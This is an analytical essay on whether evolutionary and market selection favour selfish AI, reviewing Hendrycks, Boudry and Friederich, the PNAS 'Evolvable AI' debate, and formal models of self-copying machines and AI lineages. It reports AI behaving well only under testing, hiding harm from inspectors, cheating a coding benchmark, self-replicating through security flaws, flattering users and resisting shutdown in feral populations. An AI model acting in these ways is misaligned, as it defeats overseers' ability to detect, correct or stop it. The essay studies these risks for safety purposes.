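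He also argues that a system is more likely to survive if people find it hard to switch off. GPT-4o is a mild example, because its devoted users delayed its retirement. The model's warm manner is enough to explain this, without assuming that it was trying to survive.

### Kinship and reciprocity

Animals often help one another, so selection doesn't always favour selfishness. Biologists explain much of this by kinship. A gene that makes an animal help its relatives can spread because the relatives often carry the same gene. In the usual formula, helping spreads when

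$$r\,b > c$$

where *c* is what the helper loses in offspring, *b* is what the relative gains, and *r* is how closely they are related. For full siblings *r* is one half, so the help must be worth more than twice what it costs.

Two copies of the same AI model have a relatedness (*r*) of 1, so a tendency to help each other could spread whenever helping benefited the recipient more than it harmed the helper. An AI system and a person have an *r* of about zero, so no benefit to the person is large enough for a tendency to help people to spread this way. Hendrycks reverses the inequality in Hamilton's rule, but his conclusion follows from the correct version. He adds that people are much more closely related to cows than to AI, and that we wouldn't want AI to treat us as we treat cows.

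Reciprocity can make it worthwhile to help a stranger. If *b* is now the value of the favour returned and *p* the chance of getting it, helping is worthwhile when *pb* > *c*. Hendrycks expects *b* to shrink as AI surpasses people, because people will have little left to offer. He points out that people rarely cooperate with ravens, because the two have no strong reciprocal relationship. AI systems might still trade favours with one another.

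He rejects two other hopes on similar grounds. Groups that cooperate can outcompete groups that don't, but a group of AI systems would gain from including people only while people contributed something. More intelligent systems will be kinder only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for people, and the systems act on them. He considers it reckless to bet that all three conditions will hold.

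These arguments apply better to a distant future than to the present. People own the data centres, pay for the electricity and decide which models to run, so they can offer AI systems a great deal in return. Although kinship has never protected people from AI, AI systems are currently copied because they are useful to people. The argument therefore needs an explanation of how AI would stop depending on people while people still controlled it. Hendrycks's explanation is the gradual delegation described above, so the second premise matters more to the argument than the biology does.

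### Degrees of Darwinian evolution

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI may meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They point out that the conditions are minimal and that a population can meet them to different degrees. In a 2009 book, Godfrey-Smith described evolving populations along several dimensions, such as how accurately their members copy themselves, how smoothly fitness changes as traits change, and how much success depends on an individual's own features instead of luck. Textbook cases of Darwinian evolution score highly on many of these dimensions. Other cases are marginal, such as most computer viruses, which copy themselves but don't mutate.

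Boudry and Friederich think AI is a marginal case for several reasons:

| | Textbook Darwinian evolution | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From parents, and from rivals' methods and designs |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Sometimes a redesign from scratch |
| Source of variation | Undirected mutation | Often engineers who can partly predict what a change will do |
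| Selection | Blind | By people with purposes of their own |

The first two differences offer little reassurance. Boudry and Friederich say that natural selection weakens when developers share improvements across lineages. But bacteria also pass genes between lineages, and this helps antibiotic resistance spread quickly. A harmful trait could spread among AI developers the same way if it came with a method they all wanted. Large redesigns can also introduce dangers that small changes would not.

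Most of their case therefore depends on the last two rows, and they consider the last one the most important. Even if variation were random, people could decide which variants to keep.

### Domestication under competition

Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats mostly choose their own mates, so they are often considered only partly domesticated. Boudry and Friederich write that AI remains domesticated by this test because people decide which systems to develop, approve and release.

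Selection under domestication can be strong and still favour docility. Breeders have selected many kinds of dog for obedience and low aggression, and owners often kill a dog that attacks people or prevent it from breeding. This breeding meets Lewontin's conditions, yet it produces dogs that are the opposite of selfish in the ordinary sense.

Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of "natural selection". He uses Lewontin's broad meaning, which includes breeding, to show that selection applies to AI. He then predicts selfishness from what happens in the wild, where selection is blind. They say an appendix to his paper defends ignoring the difference on the grounds that it has little theoretical importance in biology. They reply that the difference matters a great deal for predicting which traits will spread.

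The meaning of "selfish" can shift in a similar way. One could say that a cocker spaniel's genes manipulate people into breeding more spaniels by giving the dogs floppy ears. Boudry and Friederich think this description is technically permissible but adds nothing, because people's liking for floppy ears already explains the breeding. An AI system that takes someone's job on its owner's orders is also selfish in this thin sense, but it doesn't follow that the system would resist its owner or seek power.

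So the charge is correct that selfishness doesn't follow from Lewontin's conditions, but this doesn't mean domestication is safe, and the charge's proponents don't claim it does. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how efficiently they kill.

Control over breeding also doesn't prevent correlated traits. People bred bulldogs for flat faces, and many bulldogs struggle to breathe as a result, even though the breeders could see every dog they bred.

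Boudry and Friederich also consider an AI system that knows what its makers select for and hides its selfishness from them. They answer that such a system would have to be selfish already, so the scenario can't explain where the selfishness came from. This is a fair objection to an argument based on evolution alone. But training might produce unwanted aims for other reasons, and those aims would persist if selection failed to remove them. Boudry and Friederich deliberately set aside one such reason, the theory that almost any goal gives a capable system grounds to preserve itself and gather resources.

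### Aeroplanes and reactors

Competition does not always reward recklessness or make dangerous technologies more dangerous. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying became much safer over the decades as airlines competed for passengers. Passengers care about safety, so airlines compete on it and investigate every accident. Regulators enforce common standards, and an airline that neglects safety can lose its reputation or its business. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

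Nuclear power is their second example. Reactors became safer by measures such as the estimated chance of core damage, although some early critics had expected rival companies to build cheap reactors quickly and let standards slip. Nuclear power now causes very few deaths for the energy it produces, even counting accidents. Some analysts think regulation has become excessive.

These cases show that competition doesn't have to make a technology less safe. They are less useful for predicting whether it will make AI less safe. A plane crash harms the airline's own customers, whereas an AI accident may harm only third parties, as the Hugging Face break-in did. Nuclear regulators can also shut down a reactor, a much stronger power than most governments have over AI.

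Boudry and Friederich also acknowledge that engineers can list the main ways a reactor fails, such as loss of coolant, but AI has so many uses that nobody can list all the ways it might cause harm. They think this makes AI harder to regulate but does not favour selfishness, because a system with many uses also faces many tests, set by people with different concerns.

The other difference is that engineers understand aeroplanes far better than AI models. Boudry and Friederich return to breeding to address this. For most of history, breeders knew nothing about how genes work, and their experiments sometimes went wrong. Potato breeders, for example, have accidentally produced poisonous varieties. But selection was still deliberate and gave people most of what they wanted.

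### Obedience and flattery

So far, market selection seems to have produced AI systems that are too eager to please more often than systems that defy their users. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* describes strong pressure from companies, regulators and consumers for AI that is obedient, helpful and cooperative, to the point of annoying caution and sycophancy. The experiments on flattery described earlier support part of this, although they also showed that people dislike too much flattery.

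An obedient system can still harm people, because obedience protects only the person giving the orders. In Hendrycks's example of the agent told not to get caught, the agent is fully obedient, and its owner chose that weaker rule and keeps the profits. A company that wanted to cheat its customers would have no use for an agent that pursued its own ends.

Flattery creates a different problem, because it affects the people doing the selecting. A breeder can judge a dog's temper without the dog changing the breeder's standards, but a chatbot that agrees with its users may make them more confident in their opinions, including their opinion of the chatbot. It can then seem more useful than it is. Hendrycks lists both usefulness and apparent usefulness among the traits likely to spread, and expects models trained on people's approval to tell them what they want to hear.

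There is more evidence for this version of his worry than for the one about power-hungry machines. It also fits Boudry and Friederich's account, since people control the copying and choose the trait. But it gives no reason to expect a system to resist its owner.

### Breeders and ecosystems

The debate moved to biology's mainstream journals in April 2026, when PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, published *Evolvable AI* by the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. *Evolvable AI* distinguishes two ways in which AI might evolve: a breeder scenario, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, and an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises in an open environment that nobody directs. This is roughly Boudry and Friederich's distinction between domesticated and feral AI.

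One example of an ecosystem is Tierra, a computer simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved, followed by parasites of the parasites, although nobody had programmed them to exploit one another. Tierra is harmless because it runs in a closed environment.

The two sides disagree about how close today's AI is to an ecosystem. According to Boudry, Müller and colleagues see the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which agents rewrite their own code, as a step towards one. Boudry replies that the researchers are acting as breeders, because the agents reproduce according to their scores on coding tests that people chose. He is right that the researchers control reproduction, but this didn't ensure that they selected what they intended, since one agent got a perfect score by cheating.

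Müller and colleagues also object that no single breeder controls AI. Anyone can copy and modify an open model, and hobbyists, criminals and rival companies all select for different things. A developer may breed for docility, and a platform may then favour whatever keeps people scrolling. Boudry answers that dogs and crops had thousands of breeders too, and that different tastes should produce different kinds of AI rather than one dominant selfish kind. If people breed AI for fraud, he blames their intentions, as one would blame a tobacco company for an addictive cigarette.

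That answer works better when buyers want different traits than when they want the same ones. Dog breeders wanted everything from lapdogs to sheepdogs, but nearly all AI buyers want more capability. One can blame the fraudster and still think the market will supply fraudsters with ever better tools.

The strongest disagreement is over selection for capability. Breeders selected cattle for milk and sheep for wool, which don't help an animal escape, but developers select AI for intelligence, which might help it do so. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an account from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, notes that thousands of years of breeding made animals easier to control, but says that selecting for intelligence will make AI better at deceiving people and escaping.

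Boudry offers chess computers as a counterexample. Programmers have improved them for decades, and they now far outplay every grandmaster without being any harder to control. In his view, a desire for dominance has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

Chess programs are a weak comparison, because skill at chess is useless for anything else. An agent that can find its way around a broken tool or a missing password may use the same skill to get around a restriction, whether or not it desires anything. But a more capable model may also understand its instructions better. In the terms used for the arithmetic market, the two sides disagree about the correlation between capability and controllability. That correlation may differ between kinds of systems, and neither side has measured it.

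### Does AI want anything?

Boudry published a shorter version of his objections in PNAS. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be very dangerous but called the claim that it is close "overstated". Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answered on 2 July that deception can give AI systems power over people whether it comes from evolution or from training. Systems might use that power to gain further abilities, including reproduction with variation.

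In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry doubts that AI systems deceive anyone in the relevant sense. He argues that biological deception serves a real interest, because a moth with misleading wings leaves more offspring, while a language model has no such stake in whether someone believes it. The model produces deceptive text because its training data contains many examples of people deceiving others, much as it produces declarations of love when writing a romance.

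Boudry finds support in an essay by Eric Drexler, an engineer who reached similar conclusions independently. In the passages Boudry quotes, Drexler says that AI developers select parameters, architectures and training procedures, "not whole systems facing survival pressures". He adds that one AI product may combine dozens of models, each used for a brief task, with no lasting unit that could have interests.

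Drexler's description fits training well but the market less well, because developers and customers keep or abandon whole models. Dalla Riva therefore treats models as units of selection. A model whose false claims win customers could spread this way, even if it existed only for seconds at a time. But it would have to beat honest rivals repeatedly, and its successors would have to inherit the tendency to make false claims. Boudry thinks selection usually works against deception, because developers retrain a model when they catch it deceiving people.

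His point about many short-lived models is a stronger objection to the fear of a single scheming machine, which would need aims that lasted from one task to the next. However, developers are building agents that work for longer and remember more, so models could stop being short-lived if customers demand it.

### Selecting on visible behaviour

Even a breeder with full control can select only on traits they can observe. Müller and colleagues argue that people will inevitably judge complex AI by its phenotype, meaning its outward behaviour, and will therefore miss rare but catastrophic failures.

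If a model passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, its tester can be about 95% confident that it fails less often than three times in 10,000. At a million uses a day, that rate would still allow up to 300 failures a day. A flaw that appears once in a million uses has a 1% chance of showing up in the tests, but would appear about once a day once the model is in use at that scale.

Boudry accepts that people will judge AI by its behaviour and that this carries some risk. But he notes that breeders have always judged animals this way. They produced gentle dogs for thousands of years without knowing any genetics, and only recently learned to alter genes directly.

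But dog breeders had advantages that AI developers lack. They lived with their animals for years, while the leading AI model changes about every seven weeks. A bad dog could bite only the people near it, whereas a developer can run a flawed model in millions of conversations at once. A dog that behaves well only when its owner is watching will usually make a mistake before long, but a model that can recognise tests might behave well in all of them and still behave badly in use.

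Boudry also cites the commentator Will Rinehart, who argues that competition is pushing companies towards better alignment, since new models keep scoring better on alignment tests. The rising scores are some evidence that buyers and developers want well-behaved systems. They can't settle the dispute, because the tests measure visible behaviour too, and scores would also rise if models were getting better at passing tests without becoming safer.

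Developers have all of a model's weights and can look inside it for signs of what it is doing, which traditional breeders could not do with what they bred. If developers learn to interpret what they find, they won't have to judge models by behaviour alone.

### Control and detection

"Everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction", Boudry wrote in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*. The PNAS exchange adds that breeders must also be able to see what they are selecting. A simple model shows how the two requirements combine. Suppose that systems with a harmful trait would grow by a factor *w<sub>h</sub>* each quarter if nobody intervened, and systems without it by *w<sub>s</sub>*. People detect the trait in a fraction *d* of the systems that have it, and can stop a fraction *k* of those they detect. The harmful trait then gains ground when

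$$(1-kd)\,w_h > w_s$$

If systems with the harmful trait grow by a factor of 1.3 each quarter and other systems by 1.1, people can hold the trait back only by catching more than about 15% of the harmful systems each quarter and stopping them from being copied. If they can stop only half of those they catch, perhaps because the others are open models already on private computers, they need to catch about 31%. If they can stop only one in ten, even catching every harmful system isn't enough.

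In the model, the strength of each side's argument depends on whether the harmful trait brings a commercial advantage. If it brings none, *w<sub>h</sub>* is no larger than *w<sub>s</sub>*, and a little inspection keeps the trait rare. Boudry and Friederich expect this to be the case for selfishness. If the trait comes with capability that buyers want, *w<sub>h</sub>* is larger, and inspection has to be much better to keep the trait rare.

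Inspection can also make the remaining problems harder to find. If a test catches 95% of openly harmful systems but only 10% of those that hide the harm, one round of testing makes the ratio of hidden to openly harmful systems 18 times as high. With the growth factors above, the hidden systems also gain on harmless ones, because 0.9 × 1.3 is 1.17. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives a similar warning, comparing imperfect control to antibiotics that leave resistant bacteria behind. This effect requires that some systems hide their harm, and nobody knows how often training produces such systems.

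All this assumes that people want to stop the trait. Someone who enjoys flattery, or who profits when an agent breaks a rule, may detect the trait and choose to keep it.

Developers can miss dangerous behaviour until it causes trouble, as they did in the 2026 incidents in which agents acted outside their permissions. These incidents do not show that market selection produced the behaviour or that people have lost control over which systems get copied.

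### AI that goes feral

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if people did lose that control, AI systems that copied themselves unsupervised and competed for computing power and money would pose a grave danger. Over many generations, selection would favour systems that resisted being switched off, for the reasons Hendrycks gives. A rogue group could also set up such a contest on purpose. Boudry and Friederich quote a scenario by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos in which an army puts millions of robots in a walled park to fight over a factory, and the winners get to build more of themselves.

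They add that a highly intelligent AI system that escaped human control would probably plan its own successors, so its evolution still wouldn't be blind. That offers people little protection, because the system would choose them by its own criteria. They say such scenarios deserve to be taken seriously, and deny only that natural selection would cause them.

Müller and colleagues think the technical barrier is already falling. They cite one experiment in which AI systems replicated themselves without an explicit prompt, and another in which models copied themselves to other computers by exploiting security flaws. They acknowledge that this ability did not evolve, but say it makes an uncontrolled ecosystem possible.

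A feral AI population would need the ability to copy itself, variation that its descendants inherit, and enough computers to last for many generations. A large model needs expensive hardware, so its copies would have to steal computing power or earn the money to rent it. If they earned it honestly, customers would still select among them and might prefer the useful ones. Theft would favour copies that were small, needed little computing power and were hard to detect.

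Boudry expects feral AI to appear eventually, through an accident or malice, and doubts that anyone could eradicate it. He compares it to computer viruses, which have been in an arms race with security software for decades without causing a true catastrophe. Parasites also rarely wipe out their hosts. He would use domesticated AI to hunt the feral kind. The comparison to viruses is encouraging only if the defenders' systems are at least as capable as the ones they hunt, and if no single failure is too large to recover from.

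The two sides draw similar practical conclusions. Müller and colleagues want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised and complete, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. But he objects to their appeal to the precautionary principle, which says that a lack of scientific certainty shouldn't delay measures against serious harm. He argues that the principle ignores the benefits people give up, and blames it for opposition to nuclear power that led to more deaths from burning fossil fuels. He accepts, though, that catastrophic and irreversible risks may call for something like it.

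Complete control would conflict with open models, which nobody can withdraw. A ban on self-replicating agents would leave most open models alone, but regulators would need to decide what counts as self-replicating. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that nobody can enforce the line between breeder and ecosystem without measurable thresholds. They propose assessing both the model and the whole system it operates in, because a model that can't copy itself on its own may be able to do so once someone gives it tools, money and access to other computers.

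## Two economic models of selection among machines

Hendrycks argued mostly in words that natural selection would favor selfish AI. In an April 2023 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen objected that evolutionary biology and economics are both full of formal models, so anyone who expected natural selection to end in catastrophe should write one. He wanted the model to let people copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, at least in the early years. He also wanted it to let people use the contracts that employers use with staff they can't fully observe, such as paying by results.

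Cowen soon repeated the demand on the podcast EconTalk, this time to everyone who feared an AI catastrophe: "Show us your models." They mostly ignored him, according to *A basic economics-style model of AI existential risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Its author at first thought that a modeller has enough free choices to get any result. That is a real danger, but a model at least lets others see those choices, change one, and check whether the conclusion still holds.

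In October 2023, Cowen wrote in a Marginal Revolution post, *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, that "we finally have a model of some of these claims". He was responding to an earlier draft of *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper by the economists Jeffrey Ely and Balazs Szentes.

### Machines that make machines

Ely and Szentes describe an economy that makes everything from hardware and electricity. It has one unit of electricity per period, and hardware lasts for one period. Output can become either new hardware or goods for people. If the economy replaces its *H* units of hardware, people can therefore consume

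$$C = F(H,1) - H$$

where *F*(*H*, 1) is total output. The function *F*(*H*, *E*) = 4*HE*/(*H* + *E*), which isn't from their paper, gives a simple example:

| Hardware | Electricity per machine | Total output | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.33 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.67 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 3 | 0 |

People consume the most when there is one unit of hardware. Beyond that, an extra machine adds less to output than it costs to replace, because all the machines share the same electricity.

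Each firm runs one machine and chooses how much electricity to buy, but the machine's software controls what it makes. Software of type *h* turns the first *h* units of output into copies of the machine, including the software, and the rest into consumer goods. An efficient machine has *h* = 1, so it replaces itself once and uses the rest of its output for consumer goods. A small error in copying the software could produce a machine with *h* = 1.01, which makes 1% more copies and slightly fewer consumer goods.

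The machines in this economy work for firms that people own, and people can unplug them at any time. Unlike in Hendrycks's account, nothing competes with people directly.

### Prices and inspection

If buyers can read the software, each type of machine can have its own price. Suppose that self-promoting machines, those with *h* above 1, sell for nothing and all others sell for 1. In the example, electricity also costs 1. A firm with an efficient machine sells one unit of goods, which pays for the electricity, and one copy, which pays for the machine. It breaks even, as firms do under perfect competition. A firm with a machine with an *h* of 1.01 sells only 0.99 units of goods and gets nothing for the copies, so it loses 0.01 by running the machine. The firm therefore has a reason to leave the machine unplugged, which would stop it from making copies.

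Transparency makes this outcome possible, but prices also have to reflect what buyers know. If all machines sold for 1 even though buyers could tell them apart, firms wouldn't care which type they ran, and self-promoting machines would spread.

If buyers can't tell machines apart, all of them get the same price and the same electricity. Starting from equal numbers, machines that make 1.01 copies a period then outnumber those that make 1.00 by about 145 to 1 after 500 periods, since 1.01<sup>500</sup> ≈ 145. If the self-promoting type began as one machine in a million, it would take nearly 1,400 periods to draw level. (This assumes that prices don't react in the meantime.)

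Between these extremes, buyers see a noisy signal of how many copies a machine's parent made. The error lies between −*a* and *a*. When every machine is efficient, all signals fall between 1 − *a* and 1 + *a*, so a higher one exposes a self-promoting machine. Suppose that buyers scrap every machine they catch this way. If *G*(*x*) is the probability that the error is at most *x*, a machine of type *h* leaves at least

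$$W(h) = h\,G(1+a-h)$$

surviving copies. An efficient machine leaves exactly one. To see what a slight deviation does, Ely and Szentes differentiate:

$$W'(h) = G(1+a-h) - h\,g(1+a-h)$$

The first term is the gain from extra copying, and the second is the market's penalty. The density of the error, *g*, measures how likely errors near a given size are. Ely and Szentes assume *g* is continuous, so it must fall to zero at the edge of the range. At *h* = 1 the gain is therefore 1 and the penalty is 0, so some small deviation always spreads.

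Suppose, for example, that the density falls in a straight line from its peak at zero error to zero at ±*a*. Buyers then catch a machine with an excess of δ copies with probability δ²/(2*a*²), so halving the excess halves the machine's advantage but cuts its risk of being caught to a quarter. If *a* is 0.1, buyers catch a machine with an excess of 0.01 only once in 200 times, and its growth factor is 1.01 × 0.995, or about 1.005. If the signal is ten times as precise, they catch that machine half the time, which is enough to eliminate it. But they catch a machine with an excess of 0.0001 only once in 20,000 times, so its growth factor is still above 1.

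Ely and Szentes conclude that, no matter how precise the signals are, the only stable equilibrium is one in which machines make only machines and people consume nothing. The last row of the table shows this equilibrium. Each machine has just enough electricity to replace itself, so no other type can make more copies and displace it. Total output is 50% higher than in the efficient economy.

### Testing the assumptions

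The theorem doesn't establish how long the process takes. In the straight-line example, a machine with an excess of 0.01 takes about 140 periods to double in number relative to efficient machines when *a* is 0.1. With signals ten times as precise, the fastest-growing deviation takes nearly 14,000 periods. Better inspection may not prevent the process permanently, but it can delay it beyond any practical planning horizon. Ely and Szentes also test only whether a few unusual machines can begin to spread. They don't derive the path from there to zero consumption, during which people would have plenty of time to notice consumption falling.

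The result also depends on how the errors are distributed. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would catch a machine with an excess of 0.01 about 5% of the time. Its growth factor would be about 0.96, so it would die out, as would machines with any larger or smaller excess. The claim that any imperfection in inspection is fatal therefore holds only when errors near the edge of the range are very rare.

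Buyers could also be stricter. Suppose errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.01 and buyers reject the 5% of efficient machines with the highest signals. They would then reject about 26% of machines with an excess of 0.01, more than enough to make these disappear. But a single buyer has no reason to do this, because almost every machine it rejected would be a good one, and it would bear that loss while everyone shared the benefit. Much of the failure in the model comes from public goods like this one, which no firm has an incentive to supply.

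The most doubtful assumption is that nobody redesigns or recalls machines. If engineers found and repaired just over 1% of the 1.01 machines each period, their number would fall. Developers do intervene in this way. For example, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users. Boudry and Friederich count such control as domestication.

AI models don't usually copy themselves either. A developer copies them from a master file, so an error in one running copy isn't inherited. The developer can also easily check that two files are identical without understanding what either one does. Copies would inherit a flaw in the master file, but testers could then average results from thousands of copies with the same flaw. If a single measurement has a typical error of 0.1, the average of 10,000 measurements has a typical error of about 0.001, so an excess of 0.01 would be obvious.

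These defences weaken when new versions are meant to differ from old ones, because comparing files then shows only that something has changed. They weaken further if AI systems design their own successors. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) treats that case separately.

Another odd feature is that the owners of electricity keep supplying all of it after its price has fallen to zero and they have nothing to eat. They do so because each owner is too small to affect the outcome and electricity has no other use in the model. A government could cut the supply to machine production, but the model shows what prices can't do on their own, in an economy without governments, engineers or customers who complain.

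Cowen objected that rising costs would slow down machines that kept reproducing. The model partly accounts for this, since more machines must share the same electricity, but the limit comes too late to help consumers. He also pointed out that a machine might multiply at the expense of other machines instead of people. Finally, he noted that people in the model respond to a bad machine only by destroying it when they detect it, although a contract might give it a reason to behave. But the model's software doesn't respond to pay and its owner can't change it, so a contract couldn't change its behavior.

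### Helping people as insurance

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) gives people more ways to respond. The 18 November draft begins with Butler's suggestion that machines might treat us kindly because they depend on us, and considers when dependence would have that effect.

The population consists of AI instances, each a fixed amount of computing power large enough to run one copy of a standard model. Instances in the same lineage share weights and infrastructure, so a single fault, power shortage or shutdown can hit all of them at once. A generation is one training and deployment cycle, perhaps three months to a year. In each generation, an instance either provides a service to people or uses all its resources to make more instances. Lo and Zhao call the first behaviour "aligned" and the second "self-directed". This meaning of alignment is narrower than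 usual because it covers only what a system does, not what it aims at.

The model has these variables:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *f* | Share of a lineage's instances that help people |
| *p* | Probability of a shared failure in each generation |
| *m* | New instances that a self-directed instance pays for in a normal generation |
| *c* | Cost of helping, as a share of *m* |
| *s* | Targeting accuracy: people support a helpful instance with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s* |
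| *B* | Reward for a supported instance in a normal generation, as a share of *m* |
| *h<sub>H</sub>* | Instances that people restore after a failure, for each one they support |
| *h<sub>A</sub>* | Instances that the lineage restores by itself, for each one it had |

The average number of instances that each one leaves to the next generation is then:

| | Normal generation | Shared failure |
|---|---|---|
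| Helpful | *m*(1 − *c* + *sB*) | *sh<sub>H</sub>* + *h<sub>A</sub>* |
| Self-directed | *m*(1 + (1 − *s*)*B*) | (1 − *s*)*h<sub>H</sub>* + *h<sub>A</sub>* |

Suppose that *m* is 1.5, *p* is 2% and *c* is 10%. Suppose also that people give no rewards but target perfectly, that they restore one instance for each one they support, and that the lineage can't restore itself. A wholly self-directed lineage then grows by a factor of 1.47 per generation on average, compared with 1.34 for a wholly helpful one. But the first shared failure wipes out the self-directed lineage, so it has a 13% chance of lasting 100 generations. Its average is higher because the few histories without a shared failure produce enormous populations.

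Growth multiplies from one generation to the next, so one very bad generation can undo many good ones. To find which lineage will eventually outnumber the others, one therefore averages the logarithm of growth:

$$I(f) = p\log g_{\text{failure}}(f) + (1-p)\log g_{\text{normal}}(f)$$

where each *g* is the lineage's average growth factor when a share *f* of its instances help. In the example, *I* is highest when 20% of instances help. The helpful ones ensure that something survives a failure, and the rest keep the lineage growing in the meantime. After 100 generations of growth at the long-run rate, this mixed lineage is about 170 times as large as the wholly helpful one. No instance needs to foresee the failure or intend to buy insurance.

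### When reward covers the cost

Insurance isn't needed if people pay enough for help in normal times. Subtracting the entries in the table shows that, in a normal generation, a helpful instance leaves more descendants than a self-directed one by

$$m(1-c+sB)-m\bigl(1+(1-s)B\bigr)=m(rB-c), \qquad r=2s-1$$

After a failure, it leaves *rh<sub>H</sub>* more. If *s* is above one half and *rB* is at least *c*, helping is no disadvantage in normal times and an advantage after a failure, so selection favours a lineage in which every instance helps.

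*r* measures how much more often people reward helpful instances than self-directed ones. With 90% accuracy it is 0.8, so a cost of 10% requires a reward of 12.5%. Helpful instances then receive 11.25% on average and self-directed ones 1.25%, and the difference equals the cost. With 60% accuracy the reward has to be 50%. With 50% accuracy people do no better than chance, and no reward is large enough. The condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule for helping relatives, with accuracy in place of kinship.

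In a market, the obvious reward is the price customers pay. If they can recognise useful work and pay more than it costs to supply, they will get more of it. Cowen expected something similar when he wrote that people would copy the systems that pleased them. But the experiments on flattery suggest that pleasing people isn't the same as helping them.

### Accuracy and self-sufficiency

Without rewards, the share of helpful instances that selection favours is

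$$f^* = \frac{p}{c} - (1-p)\frac{1-s}{r} - (1-p)\frac{h_A/h_H}{r}$$

or zero if this is negative and one if it is above one. The first term is the value of insurance. The second is the protection that self-directed instances get through people's mistakes, and the third is what the lineage can provide for itself. With *p* at 2% and *c* at 10%, the formula gives these shares:

| Targeting accuracy | No self-repair | Self-repair at 5% of human capacity | Self-repair at 10% |
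|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 15% | 10% |
| 95% | 15% | 9% | 4% |
| 90% | 8% | 2% | 0% |
| 85% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If lineages can't repair themselves, people need an accuracy above

$$s_{\min}=\frac{(1-p)c+p}{(1-p)c+2p}$$

which is 85.5% here. Even with perfect accuracy, helpful behaviour disappears once *h<sub>A</sub>*/*h<sub>H</sub>* reaches *p*/((1 − *p*)*c*), or about 0.20. An AI lineage doesn't have to match people's ability to restore it, only to reach a fifth of it.

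Lineages could become that self-sufficient by investing in their own repair. With 95% accuracy and *h<sub>H</sub>* equal to 1, each unit of resources spent on helping people brings nine units of restoration after a failure. If a unit spent on self-repair brought ten, selection would favour spending nothing on people. The change is abrupt because both kinds of spending provide the same protection, so selection favours whichever provides more per unit.

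Growth in the AI population can have the same effect without new technology. If people can repair only a fixed number of instances, each doubling of the population halves the help an instance gets on average. A lineage with *h<sub>A</sub>*/*h<sub>H</sub>* at 0.06 would pass the limit of 0.20 after two doublings. The fixed repair capacity matters less for repairs that all instances can share, such as a software patch.

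These thresholds assume that instances in one lineage act independently, so that some help while others don't. But copies of the same model often behave alike. If all of them made the same choice in each generation, selection would favour either full help or none. In the example, full help would then require 99.4% accuracy if there were no self-repair. With perfect accuracy, it would survive only if self-repair stayed below about 0.6% of human capacity. Real behaviour probably falls between full independence and identical choices, since copies of a model may still face different tasks.

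Nobody knows the real values. Lo and Zhao say *p* is especially uncertain because there is no record of failures that match their definition. The population can also take a long time to approach the share that selection favours. In three simulations that began with mostly helpful populations, the median time to get close to that share was between 600 and 2,200 AI generations, or 12 to 45 human ones.

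### Who pays for the judging

Someone has to spend time and money finding out which AI systems help. If everyone benefits equally from helpful AI, people who skip this work benefit as much as those who do it. In the model, people who judge carefully then have fewer descendants than those who don't, and careful judging dies out. AI lineages then no longer gain by helping.

Careful judging can survive if those who do it keep enough of the benefit for themselves, but only once it is common. With the numbers above, if everyone else chooses at random, at least 71% of people must judge perfectly before selection favours any help. Below that share, one more careful person bears the burden of judging without changing the outcome.

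Treating careful judging as a trait that spreads through births is strange, because companies and governments can adopt a practice much faster than that. Taxes can also pay for inspection that no individual would fund. But the free-rider problem remains when companies do the judging. If a firm spends months evaluating a model, its competitors can get much of the benefit by buying the same one. A large buyer has more reason to evaluate carefully because it keeps more of the gain.

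### Enough help to survive

Some helpful behaviour may survive without being enough for people. Lo and Zhao assume that each unit of helpful AI activity raises the growth of the human population by β<sub>+</sub> and each unit of self-directed activity lowers it by β<sub>−</sub>. If AI's influence keeps increasing as it becomes more abundant, people survive in the long run only when the helpful share exceeds

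$$f_{\text{req}} = \frac{\beta_-}{\beta_+ + \beta_-}$$

When help and harm are equally strong, this share is 50%. With perfect accuracy and self-repair at 10% of human capacity, selection favours a share of only about 10%. At that share, people would survive only if help were nearly nine times as strong as harm. Otherwise, if AI can outgrow the human population without assistance, the amount of AI keeps growing and the human population falls towards zero.

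In the model, lineages that can't restore themselves at all cannot drive people to extinction. As the human population falls, so does the capacity to repair AI, and each shared failure cuts the AI population more deeply until people recover. This dependence gives people some protection even when it doesn't produce enough help.

Luck may decide the outcome when AI lineages can repair themselves and the size of the human population affects how much people can restore. Population growth makes helping people more valuable to AI lineages, which supports further growth, while decline has the reverse effect. In 52% of 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, the helpful share reached the required level within ten human generations. In one simulation, five early failures slowed AI enough for people to prosper, while in another with only one early failure, the human population declined.

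The model assumes the harm rather than deriving it. A self-directed instance gets some of its resources from revenue, yet the customers who pay for it apparently gain nothing that offsets the damage. This might describe a fraud tool, but an ordinary coding assistant is copied because it does something people want. If most profitable AI activities were mildly beneficial, β<sub>−</sub> would be negative and the extinction result would no longer hold.

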